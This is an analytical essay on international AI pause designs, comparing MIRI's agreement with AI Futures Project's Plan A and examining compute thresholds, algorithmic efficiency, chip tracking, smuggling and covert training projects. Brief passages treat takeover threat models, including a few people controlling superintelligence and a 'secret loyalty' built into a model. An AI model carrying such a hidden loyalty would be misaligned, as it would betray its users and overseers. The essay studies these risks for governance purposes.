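The boldest part of Plan A is what it calls total research transparency. Nearly all frontier algorithms, code and documentation would become public almost immediately, and anyone could buy compute in a research center and run experiments on the latest models. The weights, some training data and some technical settings would stay secret. To make the weights harder to steal, the plan limits the data leaving a research center to about one megabyte a second and publishes a copy of whatever goes out. A terabyte would take nearly 12 days at that rate, so the limit would slow a theft but might not prevent it.

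Publication would let outsiders see much of what a merged project's management would see about where research is heading. A company planning a forbidden run would have to fool everyone who might read its logs, which is harder than fooling a few overworked inspectors. It would also have less reason to try, because AI companies compete largely on better algorithms, and an algorithm that every rival can copy at once is worth much less to the company that found it. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* applies this reasoning to models that reason in a form people can't read. Many researchers think such models would be less safe, but each company has a reason to develop them in case a rival does so first. If every company could see that no rival was developing them, they could all avoid developing them.

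The disadvantage is that covert projects can read the published research too. As a very rough guess, 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to them. If researchers instead worked behind a security barrier and auditors released edited reports, the figure would be 47 percent. It would be 14 percent if nobody inside could leave or send messages out. AI Futures Project still prefers publication because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. The two governments would also slow the discovery of new algorithms so that there would be less to leak.

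Companies would resist, and so, probably, would much of the American government. A staff member at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calls the idea "a very tall order" in *total research transparency would be nice*. The most powerful companies in the world would have to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The staff member expects that governments will have to settle for something more limited, based on third-party audits. That would weaken Plan A considerably, because companies could again profit from secret research and only the auditors could notice.

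### Chips that the other side can destroy

Plan A deals directly with the risk that MIRI's drafters accept. The world would build far more chips during a decade of slow progress. If the deal then collapsed, Kokotajlo expects the race to restart with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute and to go much faster than before.

Each side would therefore be able to destroy the data centers the other had built since the deal. It might hold a kill switch for them, or each country might put its new data centers where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia, next to China, and China might build in Canada. AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

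*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described an earlier version of the idea, a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its projects. Under Plan A, both sides would make their data centers vulnerable as part of the agreement, so that neither had to count on finding a weakness in a crisis.

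The threat would mostly deter governments. If one American company exceeded the ceiling, the American government would have to stop it, ideally before China saw a reason to destroy anything. The destruction also would not make the world safe, because it would remove only the new chips and return the two countries to roughly the compute they had in 2029, when they were about a year from superintelligence. They would also know all the algorithms published since then, so reaching superintelligence from that point could take less time than it would have without the deal.

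### Why AI Futures Project wants many developers

The merger in *AI 2027* was a prediction, so AI Futures Project has not changed its mind by recommending the opposite. The recommendation follows from its fears about who would control superintelligence. The group argues that if a company aligns its superintelligence, a handful of people, or possibly one person, will control the only such systems for some months, and that some of their options will amount to taking over the world. Merging the companies would make a takeover more likely because even fewer people would be in charge.

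Plan A would instead let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Customers could then choose among similar systems, and citizens whose government used AI for propaganda could use a foreign system. Because the training records would be public, a company or government would find it very hard to build a secret loyalty into a model. Kokotajlo expects the companies to catch up without special help, because progress would be slow and the algorithms public.

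The usual argument against having many developers is that they race. Plan A addresses this with the shared ceiling and the loss of trade secrets, so the case for many developers depends on those two measures working. If companies kept their secrets and could get around the ceiling, dozens of developers near the frontier would be much harder to restrain than three or four.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a different problem. The scenario contains no government takeover of the AI companies, although voters dislike the companies and the president has legal powers that might allow one. The reader doubts that a government which believed superintelligence was so dangerous would leave it in private hands. This is a good objection, because only a very alarmed government would sign the deal. A takeover would not ruin the plan entirely, since auditors could inspect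 state-owned chips as easily as company-owned ones. But the American developers would no longer be independent of one another, and much of the protection against concentrated power would be gone.

### How the two designs compare

| | MIRI's agreement | AI Futures Project's Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What the limits cover | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; research into better algorithms and AI chips | Capability, under a ceiling that rises until the mid-2030s; the pace of algorithmic progress |
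| Who decides | The United States and China, unanimously, with a technical body under them | The United States and China set the ceiling; each country regulates its own companies |
| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors, the technical body and national intelligence agencies | American and Chinese auditors, and anyone who studies the published research |
| What happens to companies | They keep selling existing models but can't train new frontier models | They keep their data centers and train below the ceiling but lose most trade secrets |
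| What would end the hold | A long record of success in alignment and strong protection against misuse | Confidence that AI is aligned, which the story reaches around 2040 |

The designs differ most in how long the hold should last. MIRI would prepare for a halt of decades because alignment may be very hard. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to end the hold within a decade or two. Agreements between rivals tend to break down, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, did when it expired in 2026. Hidden projects make progress every year, and better chips and algorithms eventually allow dangerous training on equipment too small to track. MIRI would forbid research into such chips and algorithms. This might work, but it requires governments to police ideas as well as hardware.

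Both designs control research as well as compute. A document with suggestions for further work on *Plan A* includes a version that would limit capability mainly by limiting compute. This would be easier to enforce. It would also address Tom Davidson's objection that the chips that accumulate under Plan A are like "dry tinder", because developers could quickly use them for frontier research if the rules failed. This version, so far only a suggestion, would come closest to the substitution claim.

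## Whether a limit on computing power limits capability

A hold that relied on compute alone would work only if developers needed more compute to build more capable models. To a large extent they do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a common scale and relates each model's capability to the compute used to train it:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

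The constant k is the return on extra compute, and b is how well the developer uses it. On the study's central estimates, ten times as much compute raises capability by about 0.4 units, while better algorithms and data raise it by about 0.3 units a year even if compute stays the same. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects estimates that 35 to 55 percent of progress comes from software and the rest from growing compute. A limit on compute would therefore remove the source of roughly half of past gains in capability.

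Developers can make substantial progress through better algorithms. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he called compute an important foundation but credited much of the recent improvement to algorithms. If a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP had been in force since January, Anthropic could still have trained all of those models.

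*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Under Plan A, for example, publishing algorithms is safe only while nobody can use them on a cluster too small to monitor. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" may not include Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which could have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. If they did, a limit might still have stopped the models that matter most, though perhaps not for long.

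### How a fixed limit leaks

Effective compute combines the two sources of progress:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency triples every year, it reaches 27 times today's level after three years, and a developer can then match today's run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A developer that still uses the full 10<sup>26</sup> gets the capability that would take 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> today. Under a fixed limit, the leading developers therefore keep improving, and smaller ones reach the old frontier with a fraction of the chips. To hold capability constant, the authority would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous value every year.

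The tripling comes from a 2024 estimate, and newer ones are higher. The central figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is about 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The choice of rate changes the result enormously:

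| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years to match 10<sup>26</sup> today | H100s needed to do that in a month | Years until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 12,500 | 9 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3,700 | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 460 | 3.5 |
| 10 times | 10<sup>23</sup> | 100 | 2.7 |
| 50 times | 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1 | 1.6 |

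MIRI would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. The last column shows roughly how long a hold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could last before the authority had to look for clusters of fewer than sixteen H100s. It assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed and have enough memory for the job, and that efficiency keeps growing at the same rate.

Hardware is also improving, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many FLOP each year. Even if algorithmic efficiency only triples each year, the two trends together cut the cost of matching a given model to about a quarter of what it was the year before.

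These rates are among the least reliable numbers in the field. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and there is almost no public data on post-training. Some studies also assume that every company has equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, this assumption could have made the rate in one of its author's own papers as much as nine times too fast.

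Misjudging how fast efficiency grows would have serious consequences. If the authority expects efficiency to triple each year, and so cuts its limit to a third of the previous year's level, but efficiency grows tenfold each year, then after three years a run at the limit would have 37 times the effective compute the authority meant to allow. If efficiency only doubled each year, the same schedule would reduce permitted effective compute to 30 percent of the intended level after three years, and might deprive alignment researchers of the capability they were supposed to use. A fixed timetable is therefore too crude, and the authority would have to keep testing models and adjust the limit based on the results.

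The relevant estimate of algorithmic progress also depends on whose progress the authority is worried about. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a rate of 60 times a year, using only models that reached a given level of capability with less compute than any before them. This kind of estimate is relevant to a covert project trying to reach the ceiling, but less so to a licensed developer trying to go beyond it, because followers have help that leaders lack, such as the leaders' published ideas and model outputs.

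### Whether the limit would slow the algorithms too

Efficiency might grow more slowly under a limit, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary of the experiments, the transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3 times at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the study's figure for a 2023 training budget, the switch to transformers would account for 72 percent of the efficiency gains the study measured (on a logarithmic scale), and a better balance between model size and training data would account for most of the rest.

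So what looks like a steady flow of new algorithms may largely be two old ones producing larger gains as developers scaled up. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the improvement would have been far smaller had compute stayed the same. That would make a hold on compute much more effective. But the underlying study's largest experiments used about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and it extrapolated roughly five orders of magnitude to reach 10<sup>23</sup>, which is still far below today's largest runs. It also did no experiments of its own on better data, which Epoch AI thinks explains a large share of recent gains.

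Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects scale dependence to inflate measured efficiency gains only slightly. He imagines a company that trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP one year and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> the next. Matching the second model with the first year's algorithms would have taken 10<sup>26</sup>, so efficiency seems to have grown about threefold. If the company had kept its compute at 10<sup>25</sup>, the new algorithms might have been 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why threefold growth in compute between measurements can't inflate the result very much. If efficiency grew 2.5 times a year, a run of 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would match today's 10<sup>26</sup> after three years, which is less than twice the compute needed if efficiency tripled each year.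 Anthropic reached the frontier with fairly modest training runs, which also suggests that efficiency can grow quickly without much scaling.

### Gains outside the main training run

Even a falling limit would miss some improvements, depending on which FLOP it counts.

The most important of these is reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pre-training than its o3 but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, which reports these figures, cautions that the test conditions varied. Still, the pattern fits Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which finds that the best score on its own index has risen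 almost twice as fast since April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

A limit on pre-training compute alone would not cover post-training, and it would give developers a reason to do more of it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) makes a similar objection to limits based on how well a model predicts text. A better rule would keep a running total of the compute used for each model and everything derived from it, including the inference that generates practice attempts. This total would not reflect improvements in how efficiently developers use compute, so the authority would also need to test a model after each substantial round of post-training.

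Compute at inference raises a model's capability after training by letting it reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> if it does more work on each answer. No limit on training compute can cover what a model gains at inference, and the European and American thresholds that Ansari reviews omit inference.

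The user has to pay for the extra inference every time, so a small cluster could answer a few hard questions this way but could not serve millions of customers or run a large research program. A limit on the total number of chips would therefore restrict large-scale use, which a limit on training does not. The authority could also test models with far more inference than ordinary customers use, to find out the most they can do. It would have to repeat the tests, because inference is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5 to 10 times a year. At that rate, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost between $1 and $8 in three years.

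Better tools around the model are harder to regulate because they need hardly any compute. Programmers can give a model a memory, let it search the web and run code, and have it check its own work without changing its weights. Outsiders can do this long after the developer has passed every test. The remedy is to set the ceiling low enough to leave a margin for such tools and to retest old models as the tools improve. A developer can withdraw a model that turns out to be too capable if it runs only on the developer's servers, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

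Distillation means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute. A limit that counted only the student's training compute would permit this. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would solve the problem for licensed developers, but a covert project would not report where its data came from. To stop such a project, the companies that serve strong models would have to detect and cut off customers who collect outputs in bulk.

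Distillation is a limited problem during a hold, because copying a teacher model does not by itself produce a more capable one. It would mostly help developers that are behind reach the agreed ceiling, which a hold allows. The danger is that a covert project could reach the ceiling with little computing power and then use its few chips to go further.

### Limiting the experiments

The main reply is that researchers need chips to test better algorithms. If an authority limits the compute that developers may use for research, as well as the size of their final training runs, it slows the growth of efficiency. If such a limit halved the pace, so that efficiency tripled every two years instead of every year, matching what 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP achieves today would take 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after three years, five times as much as in the original example.

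How well a limit on compute restrains capability depends on how far researchers can make up for missing chips with more or better thinking. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is well above 1, extra researchers can largely replace compute, and the limit slows progress only a little. If σ is close to 0, researchers and compute are like drivers and cars, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

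*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made a first attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, for frontier AI companies, and its two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, compute and labor are strong substitutes. The other model accounts for frontier-scale experiments needing more compute as the frontier advances, and its estimate of σ is about 0. The data on research compute and wages were too limited to show which model is right.

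People who train large models tend to support the second answer. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. If that is typical, researchers need large experiments to find out what works, and access to chips is the main limit on their progress.

But this answer supports a hold less than it seems to. Experiments at frontier scale have come to need more computing power because the scale of frontier training keeps increasing. A hold would stop that increase, so a company that kept its research chips could run as many realistic experiments as before, and efficiency would keep growing. To slow that growth, the authority would have to reduce the compute available for research. AI Futures Project would do this by making companies devote most of their chips to serving customers. Even then,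 a company that lost half its research chips would drop its least promising experiments first, so progress might slow by less than half.

### When AI does the research

So far, people have done most research labor, and they can come up with ideas without using chips. AI systems that do research need chips to run, so a limit on compute would restrict both labor and experiments. This makes compute governance stronger in one way, because a company with a fixed number of chips could add AI researchers only by taking chips from other uses.

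However, the same chips can run more AI researchers every year. *The Price of Progress* estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running a given level of performance about threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed fleet of chips could run 27 times as many AI researchers after three years, and those researchers might be finding the improvements themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this feedback, with each advance yielding more AI research from the same chips and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a chip shortage would stop the feedback.

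Epoch AI's newsletter leans toward the view that limiting computing power would limit capability, but gives about a 15 percent chance that, with research automated, efficiency would rise 100,000-fold in a year. A limit on training compute would be useless in that case. Other constraints may still slow progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back millions of virtual researchers.

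Evidence from inside the companies is hard to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. This may be because AI has begun to speed up research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused compute available.

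Anthropic's progress also sped up, in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress sped up similarly in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. The likely cause of OpenAI's acceleration was reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may simply have adopted on a large scale later.

Both explanations are plausible, and outsiders can't do much to test them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even those who saw this evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

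An authority that waited for a clear answer might act too late, so a careful design would count the inference of AI researchers as research compute from the start. It could also require developers to train their models to refuse work on better AI algorithms. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to including such a ban in the rules that models are trained to follow. Getting models to obey it is harder, because a developer can disguise the work or retrain the model, and much ordinary programming resembles AI research.

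### What a merged project could forbid

A merged project could control its own researchers' work more easily, because its management could cancel that work however little compute it used. It could also stop a model because of its capabilities, without agreeing with competitors on a limit in FLOP. If the project employed most of the people who find algorithmic improvements and kept their results secret, algorithms outside it would advance more slowly.

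A consolidated project could not restrict people who never joined or who resigned. Universities, smaller companies and foreign developers would keep looking for more efficient methods, and many would publish what they found. Each improvement would reduce the number of chips an outsider needed to catch up with the project. The government would therefore have to keep lowering the computing limit for everyone else, just as it would if the companies had stayed separate.

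Licensing could provide some of the merged project's internal advantages. A license could forbid certain research as well as large training runs, and it could require a developer to stop when a model failed a capability test. But a regulator would need to understand the research well enough to notice a violation, so consolidation would control research more effectively, provided that the project's managers wanted to hold capability down. Consolidation would do much less to limit what outsiders can do with their own chips. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, then in under three years a cluster of 16 H100s could match the capability that a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP allows today. A merger would delay that only to the extent that it kept better algorithms from leaking.

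## Keeping track of the chips

If a few dozen chips may one day be enough to reach the ceiling, an authority has to know where chips are well before then. It can probably track new ones, because very few companies make them. Chips that have already left the factory are harder to track, and hundreds of thousands of them have gotten past American export controls.

### Where an authority can count chips

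The supply chain is narrow at the top and widens toward the customer:

| Step | Main companies | What an authority could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits | Machines, each about the size of a bus and dependent on ASML for service |
| Fabrication | TSMC, in Taiwan, for most leading AI chips; Samsung and Intel | Silicon wafers and finished chips |
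| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks, several of which go into every AI chip |
| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by AMD, Google, Amazon and, in China, Huawei | Chips sold, with their serial numbers and first buyers |
| Servers | Supermicro, Dell and a number of others | Servers and their destinations |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and many smaller firms | Chips installed and hours rented to each customer |

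The upper steps provide a good total because their figures can be checked against one another. If memory makers sold enough stacks for a million chips, the designers can't have shipped two million. An authority could subtract the chips that owners declare from all the chips ever made, and look for the rest. But the total is so large that small errors matter. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate that the leading designers have produced about 20 million H100-equivalents. One percent of that is 200,000, enough to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 12 days. Some chips also break or end up as scrap, so the declared chips would never exactly match the total made.

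Nearly all the companies at the top are in the United States or allied countries. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies American competition with China's Communist Party, concludes that China still can't make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it wants. IFP put Chinese output at 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Chinese-made chips are therefore a small gap in the count, but only China could close it.

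The gap may grow. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) warns that the period in which so few firms make advanced chips may last only about as long as it takes to build controls into them. Chips that meter their own use, for instance, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread.

### Following a chip after its sale

Registration records an owner and address for every chip, so that somebody is answerable for it, but the record is accurate only if owners report honestly. Requiring owners to get permission before they resell chips keeps the register up to date and lets the authority refuse suspicious buyers, but smugglers will resell without asking.

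Physical inspection establishes whether the chips are there on the day of the visit, and a count can reveal that some are missing. For example, according to press investigations collected in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. The inventory did not show where the other 50,000 had gone, and nobody has proved in court that they went to China.

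Location checks are meant to cover the time between inspections. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond can't have come from more than 100 kilometers away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data center from its neighbor. The checks also can't identify who is using the chip, and a well-resourced adversary might be able to fake the location.

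On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, but gave no starting date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. It relies on signed reports that Nvidia supports only for its newer generations of chips, which leaves out the H100. Nvidia will also send inspectors to customers' sites, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

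Congress may make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 and now one of three chip bills that the Senate may add to its annual defense bill. Companies could comply through inspections, signals from the chip or their own statements about where the chips are, though such statements would be much weaker evidence. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had assured Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement 17 days later makes Foster's account more believable.

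### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has relaxed the rules for some chips. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license sales of the H200, which computes about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. The Commerce Department set conditions for chip sales in January 2026. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the licenses reportedly allow each customer up to 75,000 H200s. A customer with that many could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a month. These rules are meant only to keep China behind, so even perfect enforcement of them would not enforce a hold.

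Enforcement has been far from perfect. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that the company itself had followed the rules.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3 percent of the world's total. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate blends two calculations. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these come from a single case, in which prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The calculation then adjusts the total for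 false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers on the Chinese gray market by what a typical dealer sells.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes 25 percent, with anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates were similar. Researchers at CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. But Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent.

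How far this applies to a hold depends on who enforces the hold. Selling a banned chip is legal in China, so smugglers have to fool only the American side. If both governments wanted to find the chips, smuggling on this scale would be much harder. But a government that wanted to cheat could use its intelligence services and its own chip factories, which most smugglers don't have.

### Chips that companies rent abroad

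Companies that can't buy chips can often rent them. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in a Norwegian data center through a subsidiary in Singapore, as Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. The data center's operator, Nscale, did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for an American stock listing, although the subsidiary provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. A location check would not have flagged this arrangement, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

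In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS, extended its restrictions to this kind of remote access. It said the rule would keep companies from getting around the limits on shipments by using data centers in third countries (BIS 2026). Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

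The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's rating on this measure is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is about 15,800. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* converts the threshold into roughly 750 H100s or 330 B200s. ByteDance's chips in Norway would total about six times the threshold.

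Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that data centers count as one if their operators link them to share work, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. The rule also applies to data centers that take on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

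The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary judged that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

All this makes it harder for Chinese developers to rent frontier-scale clusters, but it depends on sellers and operators finding out who their customers really are. The rule is also very new. It is open for public comment until January 2027, and nobody yet knows how well it will work.

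### How small is small enough to ignore

An authority can't follow every chip, so it has to decide which clusters are too small to matter. MIRI's limit is sixteen H100s. At 50 percent of their top speed, slightly more than the 40 percent in earlier examples, they deliver

16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 = 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second

A run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP then takes about two weeks. The table extends this calculation to longer runs and larger clusters, assuming the owner can link all the chips together. A cluster's power use gives a rough idea of how easily outsiders would notice it. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling.

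| H100s | Where the number comes from | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters | 4 years | 400 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 750 | The November 2026 rule | 1 month | 8.5 years | 1 megawatt |
| 10,000 | A mid-sized cluster, for comparison | 2 days | 8 months | 14 megawatts |
| 75,000 | Reported limit on H200s per Chinese customer | 7 hours | 1 month | 105 megawatts |
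| 500,000 | A covert project in Plan A | 1 hour | 5 days | 700 megawatts |

Today the clusters that are easiest to miss are also the least dangerous. Mid-sized clusters are a harder problem. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses no more power than many ordinary commercial data centers, but it could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in eight months. Newer chips need less power for the same work, so an equally capable cluster built with them would be even less conspicuous.

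Utilities already measure how much power large buildings use, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data center. But Ansari points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Inspectors can use power records to choose which sites to visit, but they still have to visit them to check what the computers are being used for.

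Better algorithms will also make the smaller clusters nearer the top of the table dangerous. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, after two years 750 H100s could achieve in a month what takes a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. Registering clusters of that size would involve many more owners, including university laboratories and small companies, and would increasingly intrude on privacy.

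### How large a covert project could be

AI Futures Project has estimated how many chips a government could hide under Plan A. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. The group is 80 percent confident that China could then hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. In the story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. One version of the story assumes 500,000 are hidden.

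The estimate relies on much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far, since smugglers had moved about 3 percent of the world's compute by 2025. The comparison is a little unfair because American officials can't reach smuggled chips in China now, but under the deal, the ordinary companies that hold many of those chips would have to declare them.

The group is optimistic mainly because a covert project would have far fewer chips than its competitors. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research, 200 times as many as a covert project with 500,000 would have. The covert project would also have trouble getting new chips while everyone else's stock grew.

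This is a good argument about who would win a race, but a covert project can break a hold without winning a race, just by training one model above the ceiling. Whether it can do that depends on how much compute the training takes, and 500,000 H100s are a lot by today's standards.

A hold is therefore safer if developers reached the ceiling mainly by using more chips. If reaching it takes a run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, 500,000 H100s would need almost 13 years. If better algorithms bring that down to 10<sup>27</sup>, the same chips would need less than two months. Plan A follows this logic by letting compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress, though publishing the research works against that slowdown.

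One critic of Plan A argues that the world would be safer if it dismantled its chips, because a superintelligence built in secret would then have to construct its own factories and data centers, and people would notice. Under Plan A, the superintelligence would have many more robots and chips to use.

AI Futures Project expects someone to discover a covert project of this size eventually. In the story, lie detectors and better ways of verifying what chips are doing make the two governments very confident by 2040 that no such project exists. The group still thinks discovery is very likely without such technology, but is less sure. The early years are therefore the most dangerous, especially if AI can already do most AI research when the deal begins.

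### Training across many sites

Finding large clusters would help much less if developers could train equally well on chips spread across many places. Frontier developers already use several sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect them across regions. Splitting a training run this way does little to hide it, since each site is still large and the links are expensive. But an authority does have to count linked sites together, as the November rule does.

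Training over ordinary internet connections is possible on a smaller scale. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s that volunteers provided on three continents. The run took about six weeks and used roughly 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10<sup>26</sup>. It would have needed approval under MIRI's agreement, although each participant could have stayed below the limit of sixteen chips.

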